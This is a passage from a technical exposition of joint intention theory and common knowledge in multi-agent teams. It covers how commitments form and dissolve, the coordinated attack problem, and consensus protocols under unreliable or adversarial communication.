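If everyone agrees, the commitments build up one at a time. At first only A is committed. When B confirms, B must also work towards clearing the road, and must tell A and C if B learns that the tree has gone or that nobody can move it. C, who has not yet confirmed, could still drive off without telling the others. Once C also confirms, the three are jointly committed.

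If C refuses because of a bad back, there is no joint commitment, even though A and B are willing. Tambe does not say what happens to B, who has already confirmed. Under Smith and Cohen's definition, B's commitment depends on A's, so B no longer has a reason to stay committed if A gives up the plan for three people. B may realise this when C refuses over the radio. If A had telephoned B and C separately, A would have to tell B. A and B might still manage the tree, but they would need a new request and confirmation, because B had agreed to a job for three.

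Now suppose that hills block A's request to C. B confirms, but A hears nothing from C. A intended both B and C at least to understand the request, so once A concludes that C did not hear it, A must repeat it. C then hears the request and confirms, and the joint commitment forms. A would also have heard nothing if C had confirmed but the confirmation had been lost. Repeating the request helps in that case too, because C can take it as a sign that the confirmation never arrived and that C should send it again.

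Finally, suppose B has confirmed and C is still thinking when a farmer arrives with a tractor and pulls the tree off the road. Because A has a PWAG, A is committed to making it mutually believed that the road is clear. A has this duty towards C as well as B, although C has not agreed to help. If A had only an ordinary persistent goal, A could drive on and leave B to turn up with a rope, since C has not answered and there is no joint commitment to prevent it.

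### The broadcast version in STEAM

Tambe built the protocol into STEAM, a general set of rules for teamwork, and used it in simulated helicopter pilots and football players. These agents carry out "team operators", which are plans, such as engaging the enemy, for a whole team or part of one. Before starting an operator, they have to form a joint intention to carry it out.

The leader first broadcasts that it is committed to the operator. The other members wait for this message and then broadcast their own commitments, one after another. Nobody starts until every member has committed. If the joint intention has not formed within a time limit, the leader broadcasts again. This procedure is meant to prevent a failure that Tambe had seen in earlier pilot agents, when one of them processed its orders before the others and flew towards the battle position alone.

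If nothing goes wrong, a team of n agents needs n broadcasts: one from the leader and n − 1 from the others. A full company of eight attack helicopters needs eight, and Tambe's largest team, with sixteen pilots, needs sixteen. Each repeat adds at least one more broadcast.

Without broadcasting, every agent would have to send its commitment to each of the others separately, which would take n(n − 1) messages, or 56 for a team of eight. If the members answered only the leader, this would fall to 2(n − 1) messages, or 14 for a team of eight. But then B would not learn that C had agreed unless the leader passed this on, which would take another n − 1 messages.

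The exchange takes only eight broadcasts, but the agents may repeat it for each new operator, so the messages add up. Tambe therefore lets them skip it when the risk of acting without agreement is too small to justify sending a message.

STEAM leaves out negotiation. A member that prefers another plan has no way to propose it and goes along with the leader's choice of operator. Members must still tell the team if they believe the operator is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, even before the joint intention forms. This simplification is reasonable for a military company with a commander, but not for three drivers deciding what to do about a tree when none has authority over the others. Tambe left negotiation for future work. *The agreement process* (Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues, 2000) studied how people handle it, using dialogues in which collaborators communicated by computer to reach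 a joint commitment.

Smith and Cohen's theory includes one bargaining move, the counteroffer, in which an agent refuses a request and asserts that it would commit to a slightly different one. C might refuse to lift the tree but offer to direct traffic around it. If A then asks C to do that, the two have a joint commitment to the new task.

Smith and colleagues add the standing offer, in which x promises to commit to an action if y ever reports being committed to having x do it. This is a more fragile way to form a team. While y is considering the offer, x does not know whether y will accept, and y does not know whether the offer still holds, because x has no duty to announce that it has lapsed. If y accepts too late, x still takes on the PWAG and must then tell y that x can no longer do the action.

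### Whether two messages produce mutual belief

A joint persistent goal requires mutual belief, with its endless levels, and it is not obvious how a request and a confirmation could produce it. Suppose A sends B a request over an unreliable radio. When B's confirmation arrives, A knows that B heard the request and agreed. But B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and so does not know whether A knows this. A could acknowledge the confirmation, but then A would not know whether B had received the acknowledgement. The coordinated attack problem, a standard puzzle in distributed computing, shows that further messages of this kind never remove the doubt completely.

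Smith and Cohen avoid the difficulty in their theorem by assuming that the agents mutually know that the request and the confirmation took place. Smith and colleagues try to justify this assumption in their proof that a standing offer can form a team. They assume that messages always arrive, that both agents are sincere, and that each agent believes the channel is reliable and the other agent is sincere.

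These assumptions are still too weak. Suppose the radio never fails and both drivers believe this, but B thinks that A distrusts it. A sends a request, and B receives it. A believes that B has received it, but B does not believe that A believes this, so they do not mutually believe that the request arrived. To get every level of belief about each other's beliefs, A and B must *mutually* believe that the radio is reliable and that they are both sincere. The exchange can then extend their mutual belief to who has committed to what, but it cannot create mutual belief between agents who start with none.

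Without these assumptions, every member who confirms sincerely still has a PWAG, and everyone who hears the confirmation knows about it. But a lost message can leave the members in different states. Suppose C is the last to answer A's request about the tree, and C's confirmation reaches A but not B. A and C have heard everyone agree, so they start work while B goes on waiting. A sees no reason to repeat the request, since as far as A knows the joint commitment has formed, and C has no sign that B missed the message.

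Sincerity matters just as much, because if agents could confirm without meaning it, a confirmation would not show that an agent was committed. Other researchers avoid this problem by defining commitments as public obligations, which depend on what agents have said rather than what they privately intend.

### Confirmations in conversation

The protocol uses confirmations only to get the team started, but people confirm far more often than that. Cohen and Levesque argued in 1991 that two people talking their way through a task confirm so often because they jointly intend to accomplish it. Suppose one person tells another over the telephone how to put a machine together. The person giving instructions cannot see the machine, so an "OK" after each step helps to maintain the mutual belief that they are still doing the job together.

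*Navigating joint projects with dialogue* (Bangerter and Clark, 2003) proposes that people also use words such as "okay" and "all right" to coordinate entering and leaving joint projects, and that these words help them continue within one.

Cohen and Levesque later suggested, in *Preliminaries to a Collaborative Model of Dialog* (1994), that people in any conversation have at least a joint commitment to understand one another. This would explain why listeners ask for clarification and do not walk away. But Cohen and Levesque expected difficulty in extending their analysis from tasks to conversation in general, because they would have to give up their simple treatment of what sentences literally mean.

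The 1991 account explains why people want to confirm, but not how an "OK" produces mutual belief. Traum makes this criticism in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, which compares two models of how speakers come to treat something as understood. In the older one, by Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer, one person presents an utterance and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They need only believe that they have understood each other well enough "for the current purpose". But each acceptance is itself an utterance that needs accepting, and so on. Clark and Schaefer reply that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. Traum objects that the evidence must eventually shrink to nothing, and that their model doesn't clearly distinguish acceptances that need little evidence from those that need none.

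Traum's own model stops the regress with a rule that an acknowledgement settles what came before it and does not itself need acknowledging. When C says "OK" to clearing the tree and A hears it, both can treat C's understanding of the request as settled. In the model, "settled" means only a current best guess, because they may be wrong and, for a while, either can reopen the matter by correcting a misunderstanding.

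## Ending a joint commitment: making the outcome mutually believed

A team that formed through a request and confirmations must also communicate to dissolve. If A is leading B home and realises that he never knew where B lives, the joint persistent goal ends, but A still has a weak goal. Levesque and colleagues derive from this weak goal a new commitment to make the failure mutually believed.

### How the duty to inform follows

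Theorem 3 states the result for a task that has become impossible. Like the two theorems before it, it leaves out the reason clause:

(JPG x y p) ∧ … ⊃ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p)] [(BEL x (□¬p ∧ ¬(MB x y □¬p))) ⊃ (PGOAL x (MB x y □¬p))])

Suppose x and y are jointly committed to p, and they do not yet mutually believe that p is achieved or that it is impossible. If x believes that p is impossible, and that the two of them do not yet mutually believe this, then x has a persistent goal that they should. The dots stand for a condition that x will not change its mind. The derivation runs as follows:

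1. Until x and y mutually believe that the task is over, the UNTIL clause of their joint persistent goal applies. They therefore mutually believe that each has a weak goal towards p.
2. So x believes that x has a weak goal. Since x is never wrong about its own beliefs and goals, x really does have one.
3. A weak goal can take three forms. Because x believes that p is impossible, x cannot be pursuing p and cannot believe that p has been achieved. That leaves only the form in which x wants the impossibility of p to become mutually believed.
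4. As long as x goes on believing that p is impossible, the same reasoning applies at every later moment. It stops applying only when the two mutually believe that p is impossible, because they cannot mutually believe that p is achieved while x believes the opposite.
5. So x believes that the mutual belief does not exist yet, wants it to exist, and will go on wanting this until it does. That is a persistent goal.

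Step 4 requires that x not change its mind. The simplest and strongest condition that Levesque and colleagues offer is □[(BEL x □¬p) ⊃ □(BEL x □¬p)], which means that if x ever comes to believe p impossible, x will always believe it. They note that other conditions would do, and the derivation needs x to keep the belief only until y shares it. Without some such condition, A might decide that he is lost, then see a church he remembers and think that he can find the house after all. He would go back to leading B and would have nothing to report. This is sensible, but A would have dropped the goal of telling B before B had learned anything, so it would not have been a persistent goal.

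Theorem 4 gives the same result for success. If x privately believes that p has been achieved, x has a persistent goal to make this mutually believed, provided x continues to believe it.

Levesque and colleagues defined the weak goal so that a member who privately learns the outcome wants the others to know it. The theorems add only that the member keeps wanting this until the others know.

They also bind x only while x believes that the news has not been understood. If A sounds the horn and wrongly thinks that B has heard and understood, he has no further commitment under Theorem 3. He still meets the definition of a weak goal, because in this logic an agent's goals include everything it believes to be true. A may then drive off with a puzzled B behind him, though neither has broken the commitment.

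### Whether B has to answer

A careful A would wait for some sign from B before leaving. Smith and Cohen include such a sign in their account of how a team disbands. In their example, one agent asks another to do something, and the other agrees, does it and reports that it is done. If the requester believes the report, both agents drop their individual goals of getting the task done, since agents can't be committed to achieving what they believe they have already achieved. But the joint commitment remains, because the agent who did the task does not yet know that the requester believes the report. Both agents are released only when the requester confirms this, because they then mutually believe that the task is done.

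Smith and Cohen, however, state these results with the assumption that the two agents mutually know the whole sequence of events, including the action itself. The agents would then already mutually believe, before the requester said anything, that the task was done. Smith and Cohen's point needs a weaker premise, that the agents mutually know only what each has said.

### The driver who knows the way home

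In the convoy, success is as private as failure, because the task ends with a change in what B believes. Levesque and colleagues define the two notions involved as follows:

(know-way y) = ∃z (BEL y (way-home y z))

(done-convoy x y) = (DONE x y (WHILE ¬(know-way y) [(leads x);(follows y)]))

So y knows the way when there is some route that y believes to be the way home. The convoy is a loop in which x leads and y follows until y knows the way.

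Under Theorem 5, if A and B are jointly committed to completing the convoy, and B comes to know the way but believes that this is not yet mutually believed, then B has a persistent goal to make it mutually believed. This follows from Theorem 4. The loop has just ended in exactly those worlds where B knows the way, so if B believes that he knows the way, he also believes that the loop has just ended. B therefore believes that the joint task is achieved and must make that mutually believed, for example by signalling, rather than simply turning off for home.

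The theorem covers only the end of the convoy. It doesn't cover behavior on the way, such as keeping each other in sight, which depends on a joint intention to drive together. In the notation, which Levesque and colleagues themselves call simplistic, B can also "know" the way when he is wrong. If he mistakes one crossroads for another, the loop ends, he signals, and A leaves. Both have then done everything the theorem requires, even though B is still lost.

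### Achieved, impossible or irrelevant

Miscoordinated termination occurs when some team members know that a task has ended while others carry on. In Tambe's helicopter simulation, the commander flew home without telling the other helicopters, which stayed at the battle position. What the uninformed members could lose depends partly on why the task ended.

When a team succeeds, members who don't yet know it often keep doing unnecessary work. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, gives the example of a team searching for something. When one member finds it, only that member knows that the team has succeeded. If the team is looking for a lost walker on a mountain, the others will go on searching in the dark, at some risk to themselves, for someone who is already safe. Duplicated work can also spoil the result, as when one cook salts the soup without mentioning it and another salts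 it again.

When a task becomes impossible, team members whose own parts are going well may not notice. If one member of a theatre company learns that no hall will take their planned performance but doesn't tell the others, the rest will go on learning lines and sewing costumes. Jennings points out that when a goal needs every part of a plan to succeed, the failure of one part makes the remaining work useless for its original purpose. The uninformed members also lose the chance to try something else. An agent that delays its own work to wait for a teammate's result loses that time if the result never comes, and an agent that chose a route because a teammate's help would make it easier may be left with a worse route than it could have taken.

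A task becomes irrelevant when the reason for doing it no longer holds, even if the team could still complete it. The cause lies outside the task, so the others may never discover it by working. For example, two colleagues might stay up all night writing a bid for a contract while one of them has a message saying that the client has withdrawn the tender. Unless she tells the other, he may go on to finish a bid that is no longer needed.

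The 1990 theorems do not cover this third case, and the alternative that Smith and Cohen added for it does not yield a matching theorem. The colleague who knows can satisfy their definition by continuing to work on the bid, so the definition requires her to inform the other only if she no longer wants to finish. This is a gap in the theory, because he loses a night's sleep whether or not she wants to finish.

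### Whether the duty belongs in the definition

Jennings objects that Cohen and Levesque's model fixes in advance both when members may drop a joint commitment and how they must then treat each other. He would define a commitment as a pledge, and put the rules for reviewing it into separate "conventions" that a designer can change. One of his example conventions suits agents that cannot send many messages. An agent whose task succeeds tells everyone with related commitments. An agent that drops a task as impossible or pointless always tells those who cannot succeed without it, but tells those it would merely have helped only if there is spare capacity.

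This flexibility is useful because the harm from silence varies so much from case to case. For joint commitments, however, Jennings requires a minimum convention: a member whose commitment to the shared objective changes must inform all the others. He thinks only this requirement separates a team from individuals whose commitments happen to be closely connected. He and Levesque and colleagues therefore agree that a team needs the duty to inform, but disagree about whether it is part of what a joint commitment is or a rule that always comes with one. Jennings's version has the practical advantage of easily covering cases where the reason for a commitment no longer holds.

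### Carrying on when a partner may have stopped

Levesque and colleagues admit that it may seem counterintuitive for B to keep following when he believes that A has already given up. But B has to carry on only if he thinks A could be mistaken. If he trusts A's judgement, learning that A thinks the convoy hopeless will normally convince him too. He may then stop following, but must himself try to make the failure mutually believed.

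Their first reason for carrying on, that A will save B from wasted effort, depends on how soon A does so. Suppose that getting home is worth 20 to B, that each wasted mile is a loss of 1, and that he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A has given up. If A would speak up within four miles, following is clearly worthwhile, with an expected gain of 15 against an expected loss of 1. If A might say nothing for a hundred miles, the expected loss is 25, and B should turn round.

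Their second reason was that the team falls apart if members quit at the first doubt, or even if they only expect each other to. If A knows that B leaves at the first doubt, A has a reason to leave whenever anything odd happens, even though he has discovered nothing about the task, and B can foresee this. A firm rule that only beliefs about the task count as reasons to leave prevents this reasoning.

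The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which does not fit B's decision to follow, fits A's decision to report much better. Suppose that each driver is equally likely to be the one who learns that the convoy is over, that reporting costs him 1, and that silence costs the other driver 5. Their average losses, before they set out, depend on what each would do:

| | Other driver would report | Other driver would stay silent |
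|---|---|---|
| **I would report** | I lose 0.5, the other loses 0.5 | I lose 3, the other loses 0 |
| **I would stay silent** | I lose 0, the other loses 3 | I lose 2.5, the other loses 2.5 |

Each driver does better by staying silent, whatever the other would do, but both do worse if both stay silent. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it undermines the first reason for persisting, because B can count on being rescued only if A will make a report that brings A no benefit. In the theory, A will want to make it because a committed agent does not drop a goal when a better option appears. The argument therefore explains why drivers would want a joint commitment that both will keep, but not why a driver who cares only about himself would keep his side once he knows that the convoy is over.

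### The missing deadline

A's new commitment is that he and B should *eventually* mutually believe that the convoy has failed. The definition sets no deadline, so A could let B follow him for another fifty miles before sounding the horn and still satisfy the definition. A could also go on wanting B to know without doing anything about it, since a persistent goal does not require the agent to try, as the example of Kohl on Mount Everest showed.

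Pynadath and Tambe, in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), note that joint intentions theory does not specify a precise communication policy, and that designers have chosen different ones. In one system by Jennings, agents announce that the joint goal is achieved as soon as they believe it. Agents that run on STEAM, Tambe's rules for teamwork, first weigh the benefits of the announcement against its drawbacks. In 1993 Jennings asked for relevant news to reach the team at the "earliest possible opportunity", but warned that agents should not broadcast every small change.

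Levesque and colleagues do not discuss a time limit for speaking up. The closest they come is an expiry time for the whole commitment, which a team can write into the reason clause q. If A and B agree that the convoy ends at six o'clock whatever happens, B will not follow a silent A all night. This limits how long B can waste his time, but A may still keep quiet until six.

One could instead put the deadline into the weak goal, so that A must want B to know within five minutes. But if the five minutes pass without a message, A can no longer believe that he will meet the deadline, so he can no longer have that goal. He then has no weak goal at all, and by the definition he and B were never jointly committed, even if the message comes only a minute late. A workable rule would have to require prompt news and still require late news if the deadline passes. Leaving this open is a serious omission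 in a specification that designers are supposed to build from, because the case for persisting depends on how long the silence can last.

### Partners who disagree or cannot be reached

Mutual belief that the convoy is impossible requires B to believe it too, so the duty to inform described in this section is really a duty to convince. If A thinks that floodwater has closed the only road but B thinks that the cars can get through, telling B about the flood does not fulfil A's duty. A remains committed to convincing B, who remains committed to the convoy.

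Smith and Cohen find the same problem in a well-known diagram by Winograd and Flores, which maps the moves open to two parties after a request. If the one doing the task says it is finished, the other may reply that it isn't, which returns the conversation to the point where both are committed to getting it done. This can repeat any number of times, and it ends only if they agree on whether the task is done or one of them withdraws.

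Levesque and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that a team can always reach the correct mutual belief. The definition of joint commitment depends on this assumption. Suppose A becomes convinced that he will never persuade B, or that he can never reach B because B's radio is broken. An agent cannot have a goal that it believes unattainable, so A loses the goal of making the failure mutually believed. A then has no weak goal left, so the UNTIL clause fails and it turns out that there was never a joint commitment, just as when one driver distrusts the other.

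The proposed way out is a reason clause q that becomes false on a set date or when a dispute is hopeless. It works better for dates than for disputes. Two drivers with clocks can easily come to believe together that it is past six, without either having to persuade the other. But to end a commitment because a disagreement is hopeless, they must agree that it is hopeless. If B still expects to win the argument about the flood, they do not mutually believe that q is false, and they now also disagree about whether the dispute is hopeless. An expiry date is safer, and a team can also use one to limit its disputes.

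Neither use of q helps a member who learns something urgent and cannot pass it on. If A finds that the bridge ahead has collapsed but cannot reach B, the expiry date may come too late.

### Closing signals and deliverables

Levesque and colleagues predict from Theorems 3 and 4 that a member who finds out that a joint task is over will usually say so, since that is typically how people bring about mutual belief. They note an exception for partners who are present together when the task ends. Two people who have carried a piano into a room can both see that it is there, and each can see the other looking at it. Pynadath and Tambe make the same point about artificial agents. If every member can observe the outcome, and the team has common knowledge of this, mutual belief arises at once without a message. So the theory predicts closing signals mainly where some members cannot see the result,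 as when B recognizes the road but no one else can see that B has.

The confirmations that Cohen and Levesque analysed fit this pattern, but the speakers had produced them before the analysis, so the confirmations illustrate the theory but don't test it. A test would compare pairs who can see each other's work with pairs who can't.

The other prediction concerns contracts. If a joint commitment ends only when both parties believe that the work is done, whoever does the work must also be prepared to show the other party that it is done. Levesque and colleagues think this explains why contracts normally name concrete deliverables, and why a contract that required someone merely to think about something would be strange. In practice, a client who wants a lawyer to think about a case asks for a written opinion.

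People who sign a contract have a simpler reason to insist on deliverables. Their interests are often opposed, and each wants something to show a court if the other fails to perform, so they would insist on deliverables even without a joint commitment. Cases in which nobody fears being cheated are better evidence for the theory. For example, friends on a mountain search radio the others as soon as they have found the walker.

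## Whether mutual belief can be reached, and whether it is needed

A joint persistent goal begins and ends with mutual belief, which Levesque and colleagues assume a team can always reach. This is a strong assumption. According to a result from distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages, if messages can get lost, two parties can never gain the common knowledge they need to be certain of acting at the same moment, however many messages they exchange.

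### The coordinated attack

Halpern and Moses take the problem from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who formulated it in 1978. Two divisions of an army are on hills overlooking the enemy in a valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals, A and B, have no plan yet and can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost in the dark or run into the enemy. Tonight he happens to get through every time. The question is how long the generals will take to agree on an attack.

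Two agents can never reach mutual belief by exchanging messages over an unreliable radio. If A sends "Let's attack at dawn", A won't attack without an acknowledgement, and B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived. Each further message leaves its sender unsure whether it was received.

A short proof rules out the cleverer procedures that this leaves open. Suppose the generals follow fixed rules under which neither ever attacks alone, and neither attacks if no message arrives.

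1. Suppose these rules sometimes lead to an attack. Of all the cases in which they do, take one in which the fewest messages arrive beforehand, and call that number d. Since the generals don't attack without any messages, d is at least 1.
2. Consider the last of the d messages. Its sender hears nothing more before the attack, so everything would look the same to the sender if this message had gone astray. The sender would therefore attack in that case too.
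3. Neither general ever attacks alone, so the other general would also have to attack, without having received the message.
4. The generals would then attack after only d − 1 messages, which contradicts the choice of d. So they never attack.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge, which is defined like mutual belief but with knowledge in place of belief. If the generals' rules prevent either from attacking alone, a general who attacks knows that both are attacking. Since this holds whenever they attack, each also knows that the other knows it, and so on through every level. An attack therefore requires common knowledge of the attack. But Halpern and Moses prove that messages that may fail to arrive cannot create common knowledge of anything. Each message that gets through adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows". Two children in the muddy children puzzle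 needed only two levels, but no finite number is enough for the generals.

Some facts become common knowledge without messages. If both generals can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five. This is why an expiry time works so well in a team's reason clause.

### A team that tries to stop together

Suppose two robots are carrying a pane of glass that will break if either stops before the other. One of them learns that the customer has cancelled the order. The robots have not arranged a time to stop, and their radio sometimes loses messages. This is the coordinated attack problem again, with "stop" in place of "attack". If the robots' rules guarantee that neither stops alone, the cancellation will never make them stop, even if every message gets through.

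Drivers in a convoy need not stop at the same instant, but joint intention theory still requires them to reach mutual belief. Suppose A and B commit themselves face to face, then set off with only an unreliable radio between them, and are careful enough to believe only what they know. If A finds out that the road is closed, the two can never reach mutual belief that it is. A can work this out, because agents in the theory draw every logical consequence of their beliefs. As when B's radio is broken, this means the two were never jointly committed. Without the assumption that a team can always reach the correct mutual belief, the theory would not allow careful agents who depend on an unreliable channel to be jointly committed.

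### Reliable channels and a shared model

Designers usually assume that agents can reach mutual belief. Smith and colleagues made this assumption in their proof about standing offers, and Tambe's STEAM agents start a task without checking that everyone heard every broadcast.

Guaranteed delivery does not produce common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2, whose link never loses a message but delivers it either at once or after a fixed delay, say one second. R2 sends a message without a timestamp. After one second, R2 knows that D2 has it. D2 doesn't know when the message was sent and must allow for its having arrived at once, so D2 has to wait a second after receiving it to know that R2 knows. R2 must allow for the message having taken the full second, so R2 can be sure that D2 knows this only two seconds after sending. Each further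 level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so the processors never reach common knowledge. They would reach it after one second if the message always took exactly one second, or if they shared a clock and R2 wrote the sending time on the message.

Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither computers nor people can gain common knowledge of anything new, because no real system keeps time perfectly. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) applies this even to two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal, since the time each takes to perceive what is happening is slightly uncertain.

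People still treat such deals as common knowledge, and Halpern and Moses explain when this is safe. A designer can have agents believe that a message is common knowledge as soon as they send or receive it. The sender will be wrong until the message arrives, but this does no harm if the agents never meet evidence against the belief and don't have to coordinate before it arrives. In a database spread over several sites, for example, the sites record a transaction at slightly different times, so their records disagree until the last site has recorded it.

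Joint intention theory requires mutual belief, which can be false, so agents can reach it by assuming that their communication channel is reliable. If A and B mutually believe that their radio is perfect, A can announce that the road is closed and immediately believe that they mutually believe it. But if the radio loses the message, termination is miscoordinated, because A drives off believing that the commitment is over while B keeps following the plan. A also has no reason to check that B received the message.

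The members also need to know how their teammates behave. For B to learn from A's horn that the convoy is over, B must know that A sounds it only then, and A must know that B knows this. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, prove that agents cannot solve binary consensus, in which they must all agree on one of two values, unless their strategies are common knowledge. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, which they also discuss, a player can sometimes make a move safely only if she knows that her partner knows her strategy and will draw the right conclusion from the move. Software agents can have this common knowledge from the start. Halpern and Moses point out that a designer can put information into every processor before it joins the system, much as all licensed drivers learn what a red light means.

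### Weaker states that a team can reach

When messages are sure to arrive but their timing is uncertain, a team can still reach weaker forms of common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define several, which allow different kinds of coordination.

Suppose all members receive every broadcast within a short interval ε of each other. A member who hears "stop" knows that everyone will hear it within ε, and that everyone who hears it will know this too. Halpern and Moses call this ε-common knowledge. It lets a team guarantee that its members stop within ε of each other. If the pane of glass can survive a difference of a tenth of a second, and the radio reaches both robots within a tenth of a second of each other, they can put it down safely.

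If there is no limit on how long a message may take, the team can reach only *eventual* common knowledge. It can then guarantee that if one member stops, the others will eventually stop too. This would be enough for a search party willing to waste some effort, but not for the robots. Eventual common knowledge has no deadline, and neither does the duty to inform in joint intention theory. But that duty is meant to produce a moment when everyone holds the mutual belief together. With eventual common knowledge, the members may learn the news at different times, and such a moment may never come.

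A team can also use its clocks. Suppose the leader of a search announces at half past eleven that it is over, and everyone is sure to get the message by noon on their own watch. When their watch reads noon, each member knows that the search is over, that the others know this when their own watches read noon, and so on. Halpern and Moses call this timestamped common knowledge. It lets everyone act at noon on their own watch, so if the watches differ by up to a minute, the members will act within a minute of each other. It amounts to ordinary common knowledge if the watches agree exactly.

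None of this helps if a message may never arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other *eventually* will too. A team with an unreliable channel has to accept some risk of failure, but it can make that risk small.

Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum (2026), in *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast*, calculate this risk for broadcasts that reach either everyone or no one, without the sender knowing which. Under one rule, each agent chooses 1 if it knows of any agent, itself included, that started with 1. If 1 means "stop", this is a natural rule for ending a task, since any agent that hears a teammate has a reason to stop will stop too. For two agents whose broadcasts each succeed with probability p of at least one half, the risk of disagreement after repeating the rule for r rounds is (1 − p)^r, and no other procedure does better.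 If nine broadcasts in ten succeed, three rounds reduce the risk to one in a thousand.

If fewer than half the broadcasts succeed, the best rule for two agents is that each adopts the other's value whenever it hears it. This works when either value will do. But an agent that knows the lost walker is safe should not resume searching just because its teammate hasn't heard the news. The results for consensus therefore apply to ending a task only if the rule doesn't make agents discard what they have found out.

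### What randomness can buy

These calculations assume that each broadcast succeeds or fails independently, but someone jamming the radio could block messages at the worst moments. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study this harder case, in which an adversary decides in advance which messages get through but cannot see the random numbers that the agents generate. If any agent opposes attacking, none of them may attack. If all are in favour and every message arrives, all must attack. In other cases they may attack or not, but the probability that some attack while others don't must be small.

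George Varghese and Nancy Lynch published an algorithm for this in 1996, which runs for a fixed number of rounds, R:

1. In the first round, one agent picks a secret number from 1 to R at random, called the key, and includes it in its messages.
2. Each agent keeps track of its information level. It starts at 0, reaches 1 when the agent has heard from everyone else, reaches 2 when the agent has learned that everyone else has reached 1, and so on.
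3. After the last round, an agent attacks if it knows that everyone is in favour and its level is at least as high as the key.

The agents' final levels differ by at most one. Suppose there are ten rounds and the adversary's interference leaves A at level 4 and B at level 3. Both attack if the key is 3 or less, and neither attacks if it is 5 or more. A attacks alone only if the key is 4, which has a one in ten chance. With R rounds, the risk of disagreement is at most 1/R.

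Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that an agent's information level measures how deep its knowledge goes. An agent at level 1 knows everyone's starting position, and an agent at level 2 knows that everyone knows it. The algorithm therefore needs only a finite number of levels of knowledge, and the adversary cannot predict how many.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also prove that no algorithm can keep the risk of disagreement below 1/R in every case, which improves slightly on Varghese and Lynch's bound of 1/(R + 1). Suppose all the agents are in favour of attacking. An agent that hears nothing must not attack, because another agent might be against it. If every message arrives, it must attack. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum connect these two extremes by a chain of cases, each of which looks the same as the next to one of two agents. An agent has the same chance of attacking in cases that look the same to it, and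 within any one case the two agents' chances can differ by no more than the permitted risk. The chance of attacking must therefore climb from 0 to 1 in R steps, none larger than that risk, so the risk must be at least 1/R.

Against an adversary, the team therefore needs a hundred rounds to get the risk down to one in a hundred, whereas two rounds would be enough for two agents if one broadcast in ten failed at random. If the adversary has to let at least one message through in every round, the lower bound on the risk falls much faster, in proportion to 3^−R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum note that the 1996 algorithm still works in that setting but may no longer be the best.

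### Deciding together when agents may crash

A team can guarantee simultaneous decisions even if agents sometimes fail, as long as messages between working agents always arrive. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) assumes synchronised clocks and a known limit on delivery times, so the agents can work in rounds. At most t of the n agents may crash. An agent that crashes may send only some of its messages in that round, and sends none afterwards. All agents still working must choose the same value in the same round.

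In FloodSet, a simple protocol, each agent sends all the starting values it has heard so far in every round. If at most t agents crash, then at least one of the first t + 1 rounds has no crash, and after that round every working agent has heard the same values. Alpturer and colleagues show that the agents can decide together after t + 1 rounds or n − 1 rounds, whichever is smaller. For example, if at most two of six robots may crash, the working robots could all agree to stop after three rounds.

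Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses had already found a protocol that always decides as early as possible, but its messages get longer as t grows. Alpturer and colleagues propose SendWaste, which keeps its messages short and decides at most one round later. These guarantees depend on how closely the robots' clocks agree. If the clocks differ by a tenth of a second, the robots may stop a tenth of a second apart.

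### Joint action without a shared moment of belief

Friedenberg and Halpern argue that a team often doesn't need mutual belief. In their main example, General Y finds the enemy in a valley but is too weak to win alone. General Z, who knows nothing about the enemy, will arrive at noon the next day, after Y has had to move on. The generals' training covers this situation. Y sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, Y receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z, and concludes that the plan has failed. At noon Z arrives and attacks, the traps stop the retreat, and the enemy loses.

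Friedenberg and Halpern take it as clear that Y and Z defeated the enemy jointly. Yet until noon Z didn't believe there was an enemy in the valley, and from 11:30 Y didn't believe that Z would come, so they never had common belief.

What they did have were the right beliefs at the times when they acted. Y believed, as she set the traps, that Z would attack, and Z believed, as he attacked, that Y had set them. To capture this, Friedenberg and Halpern assign each agent its own time in each possible course of events, such as the time when Y sets the traps. Let Eᵗ p mean that every agent believes p at its assigned time. Then p is *time-stamped* common belief when every level holds:

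Eᵗ p ∧ Eᵗ Eᵗ p ∧ Eᵗ Eᵗ Eᵗ p ∧ … without end.

An agent may also act more than once, as when Y sets traps in two places. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore let Eᵃ p mean that each member believes p whenever that member acts for the group. They build *action-stamped* common belief from Eᵃ in the same way. It can also cover groups whose membership changes, such as firefighters who arrive and leave while a building burns.

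Gonczarowski and Moses make a similar change to the definition of common knowledge. They ask what the sender of a message knows as she sends it and what the receiver knows as he receives it. If a pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver a note but always arrives, the note's contents are common knowledge in their sense. In another example, two generals want to attack at sundown and must each begin preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one sends the other word that conditions are right, by an emissary who is certain to arrive within two hours. Neither has an accurate clock, so they won't have common knowledge in the usual sense until sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But one can safely begin preparing on sending the message, and the other on receiving it. The new definition allows for uncertain timing but not for lost messages, because it requires that sending and receiving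 either both happen or both fail to happen.

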